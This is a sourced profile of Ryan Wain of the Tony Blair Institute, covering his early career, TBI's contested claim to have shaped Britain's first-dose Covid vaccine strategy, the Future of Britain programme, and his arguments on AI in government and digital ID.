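# Ryan Wain: his career and his role at the Tony Blair Institute

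## Who Ryan Wain is, and his career before the Tony Blair Institute

Ryan Wain is a British political strategist who works for the former prime minister Tony Blair as Senior Director, Policy & Politics, at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI). His TBI staff biography, *Ryan Wain*, credits him with conceiving and leading Future of Britain, a programme of conferences and policy proposals for the United Kingdom, and with a leading part in TBI's work on the Covid-19 pandemic. He also argues publicly for TBI's positions on subjects including digital ID and AI. Earlier, he was involved in student politics, the Labour Party and London advertising, none of which the TBI biography mentions. The evidence for those years is a handful of older biographies, two trade-press reports and some interviews, and most of it seems to come from Wain himself or people who employed him.

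Blair, who was prime minister from 1997 to 2007, founded TBI and is its executive chairman, according to the Milken Institute's *Tony Blair*. The World Economic Forum's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* describes it as a not-for-profit organisation that advises political leaders on strategy, policy and delivery, with a heavy emphasis on technology. In autumn 2025, Wain said in Debatable Discussions' *In conversation with Ryan Wain, Executive Director of Politics at the TBI* that one side of TBI works inside governments, then in 45 countries. His examples were support for vaccine manufacturing in Senegal, a deal with Starlink to bring satellite internet to Malawi, and several projects with the prime minister of Albania. He said he ran the other side, a think tank that writes policy ideas for leaders with a particular focus on Britain. TBI's staff costs rose by 24 percent in 2024 and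 it expanded into eight new countries that year, according to InfluenceWatch's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*, which cites TBI's annual accounts.

### Liverpool and King's College London

Wain went to school in Liverpool. He has not named the school, but in New Statesman's *The Policy Ask with Ryan Wain*, a question-and-answer piece from November 2023, he called it a "Liverpool comp", meaning a comprehensive, a state secondary school that takes pupils of all abilities. Asked what he would have done differently in his career, he said he would have thought about the future of Britain, which in his view pupils learn to do at elite private schools like Eton and Harrow but not at a school like his. He thanked TBI for giving him "permission to think". Permission was a theme again in January 2026, when the executive coach Gary Crotaz interviewed him for The Unlock Moment's *184 Ryan Wain*,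 so by then it was probably a settled part of how he tells his story.

When the New Statesman asked Wain which political figure inspired him, he said he did not subscribe to the Great Man Theory, the idea that exceptional individuals drive history. He instead named the Liverpool dockers, and said his formative political memory was of their "collective spirit and determination". He did not say which dispute he meant, but it was probably the one that began in September 1995, when employers at the port sacked several hundred dockers who had refused to cross a picket line, and lasted until early 1998. Wain would have been a child at the time if, as seems likely, he was a student leader in 2009. Rejecting the Great Man Theory is slightly awkward for a senior figure in an organisation named after Tony Blair, and two years later Wain told Debatable Discussions that "the Tony Blair bit" was what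 made TBI what it is.

As a young man, Wain worked on the checkouts at a Sainsbury's supermarket in Liverpool, and he later went to King's College London. Introducing Wain's interview for The Unlock Moment, Crotaz wrote of a moment at King's that shook Wain's confidence, made him think harder about social mobility and set him looking for a "third way" free of tribal loyalties. Blair and his allies used "third way" in the 1990s for a politics between the traditional left and the free-market right. Wain gave the interview as a senior member of Blair's staff, so it is hard to tell from it whether he held such views as a student or has since applied the label to his student self. His published biographies do not include the subject of his degree.

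Online histories of the King's College London Students' Union name a Ryan Wain as its president for two terms, from 2009 to 2011, and place him on the New Labour, or Blairite, wing of politics. They cite no source for either statement. The college's own records are better evidence. King's College London's *Financial Statements for the year to 31 July 2011* lists a Mr Ryan Wain as a member of the College Council, the university's governing body, until June 2011. The college also listed him as a member for 2009–10, with no note that he joined late or left early. Neither list gives his role, but students' union presidents customarily sit on the governing bodies of British universities, and two years on the Council match two years as president. The Tony Blair Institute strategist is also known to have been at King's, so he is very likely the same person, though no student or national press report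 has been found that confirms it.

The president of the union is a full-time elected officer. Students elected to such posts take a year out of their degree, or stay on for a year after it, to represent other students to the college and serve as trustees of the union, a charity that supports clubs, societies and an advice service. A president who also sits on the Council shares responsibility for decisions that his members may be protesting against.

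Job cuts and tuition fees both gave cause for protest. Times Higher Education's *Landmark strike vote at King's College London* (2010) reported that in February 2010 the college was proposing to cut 205 jobs, and the lecturers' union at King's was preparing its first ever ballot on strike action. The plans included abolishing the country's only chair in palaeography, the study of ancient handwriting, and scholars from around the world objected. In December 2010 Parliament voted to raise the cap on tuition fees from just under £3,300 a year to £6,000, or up to £9,000 in "exceptional circumstances". King's decided to charge all home undergraduates £9,000 from 2012 and to spend 30 percent of the extra income on bringing in and supporting students from under-represented groups.

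The regulator approved those access plans in July 2011, a month after Wain left the Council, so the college very probably settled on its fee while he was still a member. It is unknown whether the Council voted on the fee, how he voted if it did, or what he did as president during the wider dispute. His role as students' union president doesn't establish that he opposed the rise. At Imperial College London, the union president, Alex Kendall, argued that a £9,000 fee would be "far more preferable" than a lower one because it would protect bursaries for poorer students, according to Felix's *£9,000 fees “preferable” says Union President* (2011). Wain had New Labour leanings and sat on the governing body of a university with similar finances, so he could have supported or opposed the rise.

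### The Labour Party, Gibraltar and TBWA

The next known date in Wain's career is March 2017, when he changed jobs in advertising. Before then, most likely in the six years after he left the Council, he worked for Labour and at the advertising agency TBWA\London, though the order is uncertain.

The fullest description of Wain's work for Labour is that he "worked as a senior political advisor and speech writer" for the party. The phrase appears in HuffPost's *Ryan Wain*, a contributor's biography from 2017 or later, and almost unchanged in both trade-press reports of his 2017 appointment, so the three count as one source, presumably a press release or a CV. None of them includes a year or the name of a politician he wrote for. He may have worked for the party leader, a shadow minister or party headquarters, and for years or only a few weeks before an election. If he did this work after his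 time at King's, Labour was in opposition throughout, first under Ed Miliband and from September 2015 under Jeremy Corbyn, whose politics were very different from Blair's.

Labour also appears in the record as a client. The New Statesman said in 2023 that Wain had delivered campaigns at TBWA for several clients, including the Labour Party. Institut Montaigne's *Ryan Wain*, an undated biography on the French think tank's website, lists Labour, Airbnb, the supermarket Lidl, the alcohol-education charity Drinkaware and the bank BNP Paribas. The two Labour connections never appear together. Biographies from around 2017 call him a former party adviser and speechwriter but don't mention Labour as a TBWA client, while later ones list Labour as a client and omit the advisory job. The simplest explanation is that he did both and that each biography was trimmed for its readers. The two descriptions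 could also refer to overlapping work, in which he helped with speeches while working on the Labour account at the agency, and nothing published so far rules that out.

Wain's job title at TBWA in 2017 was Director of Business Development. In an advertising agency that is normally a sales post, whose holder finds companies that might be looking for an agency, gets the firm onto their shortlists and runs the pitch. Other staff then usually make and manage the campaigns. Wain may well have done some of both, particularly if he held more than one post there, but "delivered campaigns for" suggests a larger part in the campaigns than his title does.

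The Institut Montaigne biography also says he spent "a decade in the private sector", which is hard to reconcile with the dates. He left the King's Council in June 2011. In autumn 2025 he told Debatable Discussions that he had watched Blair at close quarters for six years, which suggests their association began in about 2019. That leaves at most eight years for private-sector work, minus any time he was employed by Labour. He may have rounded up, or continued some private work after he began advising TBI.

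Wain's HuffPost biography describes him as a former adviser on higher education to the Government of Gibraltar, the British territory on Spain's southern coast. It does not give dates or specify what he advised on. His most obvious qualification would have been his two years on the governing body of a large university, during the biggest change to English student finance in a decade.

HuffPost also listed two voluntary posts for Wain, as a governor of a primary school in inner London and as a trustee, or board member, of the Prison Radio Association, a charity that makes radio for people in prison. He had changed jobs at least once but was still a trustee when he wrote for Institut Montaigne as an adviser to TBI. His role at the charity seems to have influenced his politics. When the New Statesman asked him in 2023 which policy the government should scrap, he chose short prison sentences,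 saying they wreck families and lead to more crime in the long run.

### The Unlimited Group

In March 2017 Wain became the first chief marketing officer of the Unlimited Group, a London-based collection of agencies in data, digital, insight, public relations and advertising. The appointment is the best-documented step of his early career, with trade coverage at the time in Ads of Brands' *Ryan Wain appointed to spearhead marketing at the Unlimited Group* (2017) and MediaPost's *The Unlimited Group Hires First CMO*.

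The company's parent had traded as Creston, but in autumn 2016 the agencies dropped that name and all took on the Unlimited brand. Late that year Dbay Advisors, already a large shareholder, bought the business for an estimated $95 million and took it private. By MediaPost's count, it had 25 agencies and 900 staff in Britain, Europe and the United States. Wain's job was to establish the new brand with clients. He had to win new accounts and more work from existing clients, for instance by persuading a client of the group's PR agency to hire its data agency too. He reported to the chairman, Tim Bonnet.

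TBWA belongs to the American advertising conglomerate Omnicom. In autumn 2016, Unlimited was suing Omnicom for trademark infringement over Omnicom's creation of an agency called We Are Unlimited to handle McDonald's advertising in the United States. Unlimited dropped the suit in February 2017, a month before it announced that it had hired Wain from one of Omnicom's London agencies.

Barrie Brien, the group's chief executive, called Wain "a natural communicator", and Wain predicted that the Unlimited offer would "become a famous one". Such quotes are standard in company announcements, and both outlets were working from the same announcement. Their reports are therefore good evidence of what the job was and when he got it, but not of how well he did it. There is no record of when he left, though it was presumably close to when he started working with Blair in about 2019.

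### The lost selection

At some point Wain tried to become a Member of Parliament. In Britain, anyone who wants to stand for a party must first win a parliamentary selection, in which local party members choose their candidate for the seat. The contenders canvass members, often one by one, then give speeches and answer questions at a meeting called a hustings before the members vote. The selection matters more than the election in seats the party can count on winning.

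Wain lost a candidate selection by five votes, according to The Unlock Moment, where Crotaz wrote of the "emotional brutality of hustings" and presented the defeat as something Wain had recovered from. The party was presumably Labour, given everything else he had done, but the seat, the year and the winner are unknown. The number of members who voted is also unknown, so it is hard to judge how close the result was. Wain may already have been working for Blair when he stood.

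## Joining the institute, the pandemic work and the Future of Britain programme

Wain probably started working with Blair in about 2019, though this is inferred only from his remark to Debatable Discussions about six years close to him. The earliest dated record of him at TBI is from February 2022, when Downtown in Business, a business networking organisation, made him its London chair in place of Simon Danczuk, a former Labour MP. He was already TBI's Executive Director of Politics, according to the organisation's *DIB appoints Ryan Wain as London Chair* (2022). He had presumably been at TBI for some time, because it says he helped to lead its work on the pandemic.

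His first title was probably Strategic Advisor to TBI and its executive chairman, which appears in his undated biography for Institut Montaigne. An adviser can be an employee or an outside consultant, so the six years may include a period before he joined the staff. His later titles appear in interviews and biographies, including one for Progressive Governance, a series of centre-left conferences.

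| Date of source | Title | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Undated | Strategic Advisor to TBI and its Executive Chairman | Institut Montaigne |
| February 2022 | Executive Director of Politics | Downtown in Business |
| November 2023 | Executive Director, Politics, Insight and Engagement | New Statesman |
| Undated | Executive Director, Politics | Progressive Governance |
| Autumn 2025 | Executive Director of Politics | Debatable Discussions |
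| January 2026 | Senior Director, Policy & Politics | The Unlock Moment |
| August 2026 | Senior Director, Policy & Politics | TBI staff biography |

The title "executive director of politics and policy" appears in none of these sources. His title last changed between autumn 2025 and January 2026, and TBI does not seem to have explained why. In most organisations an executive director outranks a senior director, so the change doesn't look like a promotion. TBI most likely renamed the job, because Wain was already running the think-tank side under the old title and his biography is almost word for word the same under the new one. TBI still listed him as Senior Director at the end of August 2026. He probably still holds the post in December, but there is no later confirmation.

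### The first-dose strategy

TBI's boldest claim about Wain, made in his staff biography, is that he played "a leading role" in Covid-19 work that "changed government policy on vaccines" to a first-dose strategy, and that this prevented thousands of deaths. The strategy very probably did prevent thousands of deaths, but the evidence that TBI brought it about is much weaker.

Britain began vaccinating in December 2020 with far less vaccine than it needed. Both the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine that followed required two doses. The cautious approach was to hold back stock for the second dose and give it after three or four weeks. Under a first-dose strategy, health services use the early supply to give as many people as possible one dose, and delay the second until more vaccine arrives. Britain delayed the second dose by up to 12 weeks.

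With a fixed supply, this protects more people in the short term as long as one dose gives more than half the protection of two. Pfizer had not tested its vaccine as a single dose, so scientists had to infer how well one dose worked. According to BBC News' *Coronavirus*, the trial showed 52 percent protection between the two jabs, but that included the days before the first jab had taken effect. In the six days after the second jab, before it could have had much effect, protection was 90.5 percent. David Salisbury, who ran immunisation at the Department of Health until 2013, credited this to the first dose, and compared 91 percent protection from one dose with 95 percent from two. On his figures, 1,000 doses would protect about 475 people if 500 had two each, and about 910 if 1,000 had one each. Even at 52 percent, single doses would still protect 520.

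Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, made the same argument at a press conference, according to a transcript published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). He said a longer gap between doses would double the number of people vaccinated over three months. The country would therefore gain if one dose gave more than 50 percent protection, and he expected it to give a lot more. The main uncertainty was how long that protection would last. If it faded within a few weeks, people waiting for their second dose would lose much of the benefit.

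Keeling, Moore and colleagues (2023) give the best estimate of the effect in *The impacts of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose separation and targeting*. They fitted a model to the recorded epidemic in England, then simulated December 2020 to September 2021 again with second doses given after three weeks and the same number of doses per day. In the model, the shorter gap led to 4,600 more deaths and 38,400 more hospital admissions, or 7,400 more deaths and 56,600 more admissions when they also allowed for the weaker antibody response that a short gap produces. With margins of error, they estimated that the longer gap averted between 4,000 and 9,000 deaths. The totals in the paper's table imply larger differences, of about 8,100 and 13,700 deaths, so the exact number is uncertain, but all the estimates are in the thousands.

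The researchers assumed that people would have behaved the same way, and that ministers would have lifted restrictions on the same dates, however many people were dying. More deaths would probably have made both more cautious, which would narrow the gap. But the researchers also assumed that a three-week interval protected equally well against severe disease, which may understate the benefit of waiting.

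The benefit of a longer gap between doses also depended on local conditions. *The impact of prioritisation and dosing intervals*, a European study, modelled a much slower rollout than Britain's, with 0.1 percent of the population vaccinated per day. In the model, a 12-week gap cut deaths by 4 percent and hospital admissions by 3 percent but raised infections by 2 percent. In May 2021 Britain shortened its gap to eight weeks over concerns that one dose gave too little protection against the new Delta variant.

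### Whether TBI changed the policy

The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), a group of independent experts, advises British ministers on how to use vaccines. It discussed a longer gap between doses at the end of November 2020, more than three weeks before Blair proposed one in public. Its Covid-19 chair described the discussions in Lim (2025), *Third Witness Statement of Wei Shen Lim*. Members saw modelling in which a longer gap doubled the number of people with one dose in the short term. But the regulator had not yet authorised any vaccine, and members were wary of recommending a schedule outside the terms it was likely to set.

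They agreed to look again if there was a "substantial change in the epidemiology", according to minutes that Whitty quoted in his statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). In its advice of 2 December, *Priority groups for coronavirus COVID 19 vaccination* (2020), the JCVI acknowledged some evidence of high short-term protection from a single dose but kept to the two-dose schedule.

That change came within weeks, when the more transmissible Alpha variant took hold. On 21 December officials from 10 Downing Street and the health department separately asked Whitty's deputy, Jonathan Van-Tam, about delaying second doses. He replied that he was already leading work on the idea and was preparing a letter to the regulator that night. The next day the JCVI agreed that the interval could be as long as 12 weeks for both vaccines. Lim cited trial data that suggested good protection after one dose,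 and AstraZeneca trials that had shown a better immune response when the second came later. He also cited the high number of infections and the fact that the health service could give vaccines faster than it was receiving them.

Blair made his proposal in an article for The Independent, *We are in a race against time*, apparently published that same evening, judging by the timestamp on his byline photograph. He asked the government to consider using all the doses available in January as first doses, with second doses two to three months later. The article came too late to have prompted the officials' questions of the day before, and almost certainly too late to have influenced the committee's meeting.

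Blair's proposal looked influential because the idea still seemed radical in public, as the JCVI had not announced its decision. When BBC News reported it, Wendy Barclay of Imperial College London agreed that it was "too risky" without further evidence. Her colleague Neil Ferguson told MPs that giving only one dose would require a new submission to the regulator, although Blair was proposing to delay the second dose, not to drop it. The health department replied only that vaccination would speed up as more doses arrived. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre was right to have "no doubt that JCVI is very aware of the issues".

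On 30 December the regulator authorised the AstraZeneca vaccine, the JCVI published its new advice and the chief medical officers of the four UK nations endorsed that advice. To anyone following the news, the government appeared to have adopted Blair's idea in eight days. That day, in *Statement on approval of Oxford University/AstraZeneca vaccine*, Blair (2020) repeated the case for his idea and called that case "overwhelming".

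Blair or his staff could have lobbied for the change in private before 22 December. Neither Lim nor Whitty mentions TBI in his account of the decision, but Whitty does not explain what prompted the two enquiries on 21 December, and Blair, as a former prime minister, had ways of reaching Downing Street. Evidence of earlier contact would make TBI's claim more credible, but TBI would still have to account for the JCVI's discussions in November and the work Van-Tam already had under way.

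TBI has a better case for saying that Blair helped win support for the policy, which was controversial. The BMJ's *Covid-19* (2020) reported that the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, called the order to reschedule second doses "totally unfair". Whitty recalled that Pfizer understood the public health argument but could not endorse the change. The chief medical officers wrote to doctors that for every 1,000 people who got a second dose in January, 1,000 others would go without substantial initial protection. About 30 million people in the priority groups were still unvaccinated. The BMJ's *Maximising the benefit of the UK covid-19 vaccination programme* (2021) estimated that every 260 to 330 first doses given to people over 80 would prevent one death. Hearing a former prime minister make the same argument on national radio may have made the decision easier for ministers to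 defend, though it is hard to say by how much.

The government did not follow Blair on who should get the vaccine. He wanted to keep prioritising frontline health staff and the most vulnerable, but also to consider vaccinating people likely to spread the virus, such as students. The JCVI kept to an order based mainly on age and medical risk, which it estimated would cover around 99 percent of preventable deaths, according to the UK government's *JCVI issues advice on the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine*. Modelling by Keeling and colleagues supports the committee's choice, with 61,200 deaths under the order England used and 84,500 if the youngest adults were vaccinated first. Blair never proposed going that far, so the result raises doubts about the direction of his suggestion but does not test the suggestion itself.

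Wain's own part is harder to establish. Blair did not name him in the article, and mentioned TBI's research only in connection with testing. TBI says Wain had a leading role in "developing, delivering and communicating" its pandemic work, which could mean anything from devising the first-dose proposal to arranging Blair's radio appearances. Given his years in advertising, communication is the most likely of the three, but that is a guess. TBI also says he worked with Sir John Bell, an Oxford professor of medicine, and David Agus, an American cancer doctor, but not on what. He may well have been important to a well-timed public campaign, but the government's advisers had already reached the same policy independently.

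### Future of Britain

TBI says that Wain conceived and led Future of Britain. This is easier to accept than the claim about vaccines, because TBI should know who ran its own programme, but it is the only source for whose idea the programme was. Wain told Debatable Discussions that the staff develop policies and also try to explain why the country is in its current state.

The programme held its first conference in London in June 2022. Keir Starmer appeared on stage with Blair at the second, in July 2023, a year before Starmer became prime minister. A third followed in July 2024, days after Labour won the general election. In August 2026 TBI's biography of Wain still mentioned only "two hugely successful conferences", probably because TBI wrote that passage before the third and never updated it. "Hugely successful" is TBI's own description, and Starmer's appearance is better evidence that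 the programme had the attention of Labour's leaders before they took office.

Its best-known proposal is digital ID, a version of which the government announced in 2025. In November 2023 Wain told the New Statesman that Britain should copy Canada, which he said had merged small pension pots into "megafunds" that owned more of the UK than British pensioners did. He was speaking for himself, not listing the programme's policies. A year later Labour's chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced plans for pension megafunds and cited Canada and Australia as models. But the previous Conservative government had already been pushing pension schemes to merge, and many people in finance were recommending the Canadian approach, so TBI was at most one influence among several.

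On immigration, Labour disagreed with Wain about work visas. He had wanted to make it easier to recruit foreign workers in industries with many vacancies, such as hospitality and construction, but in 2025 the government tightened the visa rules. Wain had also called for an alternative to the Conservatives' plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, and Labour scrapped that plan. In autumn 2025 he told the hosts of Debatable Discussions that TBI was not involved in another of the government's immigration policies, a tougher English-language requirement. He personally supported the requirement, provided that the state also offered English lessons, which the Conservative-led government had cut during the austerity years.

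In the same interview he said Labour was struggling because it was trapped by three "markets" it was afraid of upsetting. The first was voters. Reform UK, Nigel Farage's right-wing populist party, was second in 89 Labour seats and the Greens were second in about 40, so the government was trying to appeal to both parties' voters at once. The second was Labour's own MPs, who had shown over welfare cuts that they could block legislation. The third was the investors who lend to the government and want sound public finances. He thought a "bold, radical, transformative, credible plan" would satisfy all three.

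Wain called this analysis "quite unsophisticated", and its weak point is the idea that one plan could please everyone. Many Labour MPs want more spending than lenders are comfortable with, and voters tempted by Reform and by the Greens often want opposite things. He may be right that people will accept a policy they dislike if it belongs to a plan they believe in, but he gave no example of a government that had persuaded them to do so. He said TBI was trying to produce such a plan and that he "would love the government to grab hold of that". Labour had been in office for over a year by then, so he evidently did not think it had adopted the whole programme.

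## His part in the institute's work on AI and digital government

Wain is mainly a public advocate for TBI's work on AI and digital government. He co-wrote at least one of its papers, on digital ID, in September 2025. He probably has some say over the rest, since he told Debatable Discussions that autumn that he ran TBI's think-tank side. But there is little evidence that he directs its AI policy, and two colleagues have at least as strong a claim to that role.

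### Who is responsible for AI policy

Benedict Macon-Cooney, TBI's chief policy strategist, is "responsible for the Institute's policy output", including science, technology and government innovation, according to edie's *Benedict Macon-Cooney*, a conference speaker's biography. Patrick Loughran, who rejoined TBI in 2025 as Chief Global Affairs Officer, is responsible for policy, communications and politics, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Patrick Loughran*. Judging by the titles, Loughran is probably senior to both Macon-Cooney and Wain, with Macon-Cooney in charge of the content of the policies and Wain in charge of the politics around them. Wain could still fairly say he ran the think tank if he meant managing its staff or its British programme.

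Wain may since have taken over some of Macon-Cooney's work. Macon-Cooney's biography is undated and may be out of date. InfluenceWatch cites a Financial Times report that TBI was restructuring in October 2025, and Wain's title gained the word "Policy" soon afterwards. The title change is weak evidence, though, because a TBI press release still called him an executive director in January 2026. TBI's staff biography of Wain does not mention AI.

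Macon-Cooney also led New National Purpose, TBI's series of reports on science and technology policy, co-written by Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague. In the first report, published in February 2023, they argued for a "strategic state" that would make the most of AI, biotechnology and climate technology, according to Computer Weekly's *Tony Blair and William Hague call for a remade strategic state*. They also wanted the government to provide a comprehensive digital identity itself instead of approving various products under separate schemes, as Burt and Hersey reported in *Tony Blair Institute calls for decentralized government-issued digital ID for all*. Digital ID was therefore TBI policy more than two years before Wain co-wrote his paper on it.

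The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) now groups much of this work under the name "reimagined state", which *The Reimagined State* defines as a framework for rebuilding government around new technology rather than putting existing services online. The same page links TBI's papers to newspaper articles by its staff, which gives a rough idea of who argues for what.

| TBI paper | Who argued for it in public |
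|---|---|
| Preparing the NHS for the AI Era | Charlotte Refsum, Director of Health Policy, April 2025 |
| Governing in the Age of AI: Reimagining Local Government | Alexander Iosad, then Director of Government Innovation Policy, July 2025 |
| Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI | Wain in The Independent, January 2026 |
| Policing That Makes Britain Safer | Wain in The Telegraph, February 2026 |

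Wain promoted the institute's public-services report in an article for The Independent, but that does not show that he wrote it. He called it "the Tony Blair Institute's new paper", which would be an odd way to describe his own work. When the Tony Blair Institute (2026) announced the paper, it quoted Iosad, who has since left his post, on the main argument and Wain only on digital ID. Wain spent years in advertising, so promoting his colleagues' ideas to voters and ministers would be a natural job for him.

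In September 2026 TBI published new reports on AI and government, and Blair was their public face. *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'* (Koopman, 2026) quoted him calling AI "the defining technological reality of our age". *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (Harding, 2026) also attributed the argument to Blair. Wain's part in these reports, if he had one, is unknown.

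### Wain's arguments about AI

Wain set out his political case for AI in *If progressives don't harness AI, the populist right will*. The article appeared on LabourList, a news site for Labour supporters, on 11 January 2025, two days before Keir Starmer gave a speech promising to make Britain an AI superpower. Wain argued that voters were right to think the status quo was failing, and that Reform UK would win them over if Labour drifted into defending it. He wanted Labour to use AI to build an "enabling state", neither big nor ideologically small. AI tutors would adapt to each pupil, and the health service would continually assess each patient's risks and offer treatment early. These services would need data, which each citizen would control through a digital identity. He pointed to the alliance of technologists and populists in the United States as a sign that the right would take the lead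 on AI if progressives didn't.

That last step is the weakest. The American example shows that technology founders can ally with right-wing populists, but it doesn't show that British populists wanted AI-run public services. Reform turned out to be more interested in campaigning against digital ID, which Wain's whole plan depended on, than in adopting it first. By autumn 2025 he was complaining about the party's opposition.

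The article also did not discuss jobs. Days later, Sharon Graham, the leader of the trade union Unite, warned of AI surveillance at work and "discrimination by algorithm" in hiring and discipline. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a centre-left think tank, said AI could eliminate eight million jobs in Britain with no economic gain, or eliminate none and add up to £306 billion a year to GDP. Because unions help to fund Labour, anyone asking the party to make AI central to government needs some answer to their concerns, which Wain did not offer.

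In his Independent article on reforming the state, *There's one thing that could improve all public services*, Wain argued that New Labour applied a theory across government that choice and competition would raise quality. In his view, governments since then have reformed one department at a time, so a person with a mental health problem may pass from a doctor to the benefits system without anyone dealing with the cause. He proposed a state that uses data to make services personal, preventive and available 24 hours a day.

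Wain cited shorter NHS waiting times and public satisfaction of 70 percent in 2010 as evidence for the old theory. But New Labour also raised health spending substantially, as he partly acknowledged, so those results can't show how much the theory contributed. That is a problem for the article, because according to its headline, more money is not the answer.

His most detailed text on AI is the Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining the State* (2025), subtitled "A Playbook for 2026" and addressed to political leaders anywhere. Its first recommendation is an AI sovereignty plan. The United States and China control more than 90 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so he considered it a "vanity project" for a country to try to build its own frontier model in isolation. He argued that leaders should control what is critical, such as national-security data and digital identity, steer the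 market where they have leverage, for instance through government purchasing, and depend on foreign partners for the rest, including American cloud companies for the most advanced computing. He thought Britain's best chance was to lead in applying AI to health, life sciences and clean technology.

This is sensible about costs, but it depends heavily on what a country can safely rely on others for. A government that runs public services on AI and relies on foreign companies for computing may have much less control over those services than it thought. Wain wrote that TBI would publish a fuller analysis of sovereignty, and the playbook does not say what a country should do if a partner cuts off access or raises its prices.

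### AI risk and regulation

Wain has said little about the dangers of AI itself. In the playbook he praised the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, as an example of a new institution built for speed rather than for its test findings. He wanted other new institutions to protect countries from electoral interference and disinformation. He also wanted governments to build AI weaponry and adopt live facial recognition in policing. On facial recognition, he wrote: "Privacy debates are vital, but they should shape implementation, not block it."

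He also thought AI could change punishment by replacing the "warehousing" of prisoners with electronic monitoring, which fits his long-standing opposition to short prison sentences. None of these articles discusses whether AI companies should need permission to release a powerful model, who should be liable when one causes harm, or whether people could lose control of such systems.

TBI as an organisation went further in its September 2026 reports, which came out soon after the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic with a warning that developers were "gambling with our lives". The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then backed calls to pace development at the frontier. According to Koopman, TBI wanted a much bigger system of independent testing, but also argued that slowing the adoption of AI would leave countries poorer and less secure. Wain's playbook, which he wrote nine months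 earlier, is consistent with that position, but it is not known whether he has his own view on testing or pacing.

### The case for digital ID

Digital ID is the technology policy Wain is most closely connected with. He had argued for something similar in July 2021, writing on LabourList that Labour should back Covid passports because they would "save lives and win votes". He likewise argues that digital ID would both benefit the public and win votes.

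Puddick and Wain (2025), in *Time for Digital ID*, proposed a government-issued digital identity for every adult resident, probably on a phone, with printed codes or kiosks for people without phones. People would use it to prove who they are, to prove facts such as their age or right to work, and to access public services. Departments would keep their own records, and the system would link them without creating a single large database. TBI published the paper on 24 September 2025, and Starmer announced a national scheme within days.

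The government presented its scheme as a measure against illegal working, and Wain defended it on those grounds. He told Debatable Discussions that digital ID should make "life as difficult as possible for people who shouldn't be here" and as easy as possible for those who should. British employers must already check that new staff have the right to work. Puddick and Wain argued that many of these checks still relied on paper, that forged passports sold for around £12,500, and that over 60 percent of employers wrongly believed recruitment agencies were responsible for the checks. A digital check would be harder to cheat and would leave a record officials could audit.

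This would help with forged documents and careless employers. It would do much less about an employer who knowingly hires people illegally, pays cash and never makes a check. In *Andy Burnham's ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, an Institute for Government article, Dunlop and Rutter (2026) complained that ministers never explained why such employers would be more diligent with a digital ID than with paper. Puddick and Wain conceded that digital ID "does not directly target rogue employers" but thought it would still close loopholes that those employers exploit. That is plausible where a worker also needs to rent a home or open a bank account.

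Wain cared more about public services. He told Debatable Discussions that transforming them was "the big opportunity", and in January 2026 he called it "the real argument for digital ID". In one of the paper's examples, the state would find a birth in NHS records, check the parents' earnings with the tax authority and offer child benefit without anyone filling in a form. But proving who someone is would be only a small part of that. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, said in *Managing digital identity* that public services use different identifiers, including National Insurance and NHS numbers. The government would have to match each person to the right record in each service and then connect those records, despite old systems and inconsistent data.

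Wain's figure of at least £2 billion a year in savings is TBI's own estimate. It consists of £1.25 billion from reduced benefit fraud, £0.6 billion from extra tax revenue and £0.2 billion from better-targeted crisis support, against running costs of about £100 million. The official forecaster later estimated that the government's scheme could cost £1.8 billion over three years, according to PoliticsHome's *Confusion in Whitehall over Burnham plan to scrap digital ID*. That averages £600 million a year, though it covers the years when the government would have been building the system. The savings could still exceed the costs, but only if the fraud estimate is roughly right.

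The political half of the case rested on a June 2025 poll for TBI, in which 62 percent supported digital ID and 19 percent opposed it. The pollsters first described the uses of digital ID and what it meant for data sharing, so the result shows what people thought after a calm explanation. People got no such explanation in the public argument that followed. Puddick and Wain seriously misjudged the political risk when they concluded that it lay in "delivery rather than acceptance".

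### Civil liberties and Owen Jones

Opponents objected to the use of biometric data and to needing identification for everyday business, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *The problem with digital IDs*. Almost three million people signed a petition against the scheme. Blair's government had passed a law for biometric identity cards in 2006, but the next government abolished them.

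In autumn 2025 Wain debated digital ID on BBC Radio 5 with Owen Jones, a left-wing columnist. By Wain's account, the only one available here, Jones mentioned the Stasi, the East German secret police, and argued that Britain might soon elect a Trump-like leader who could abuse the system. Wain replied that the Stasi had managed to be authoritarian without digital ID. He also said Jones was on the same side as the Trump-like figure he feared, meaning Nigel Farage, who opposed the scheme.

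Neither reply deals with Jones's argument. The Stasi managed without digital ID, but that doesn't show it would be useless to a repressive state. A leader who opposes a system while out of power may welcome it once in office.

In the paper, Puddick and Wain gave a better answer by pointing to Estonia, which has had digital ID since 2002 and scores 96 out of 100 in Freedom House's ratings of political freedom, and to Norway and Sweden, where digital ID is common and which rank among the world's strongest democracies. They also cited research suggesting that digital tools make a country repressive only if it already has a history of repression. They wanted citizens to be able to see who had looked at their data and to prove they were over 18 without giving their date of birth.

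This is good evidence that digital ID doesn't turn democracies into dictatorships. But Jones was worried about a government that was already authoritarian when it inherited the system, and the record of well-run democracies offers little evidence about that. Keeping data in separate departments would make abuse harder, but a future government with a majority could change the rules. The risk is also greater for the services Wain is keenest on. A right-to-work check needs very little information, but he wrote in 2025 that the "real magic" would come from insights across health, education and other services. Wain accepted that there were legitimate concerns for the system's designers to address, but he told Debatable Discussions that opponents had "moved straight to big brother".

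### How the government's scheme ended

In January 2026 Starmer dropped the requirement for workers to use the new digital ID. Employers would still have to make digital right-to-work checks but could accept an electronic visa or passport, according to Full Fact's *Digital ID*. Wain called this "a change in approach, not a change in direction" in UKTN's *Digital ID is still 'essential' despite U-turn, says Tony Blair Institute* (2026), and said people would choose digital ID if it made life easier.

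Wain's argument about public services had merit. The National Audit Office found that, outside countries with a history of mandatory identity systems, digital identity succeeds when people find it useful. But he was presenting a defeat in a positive light, because the change removed much of the case on illegal working that he had made a few months earlier.

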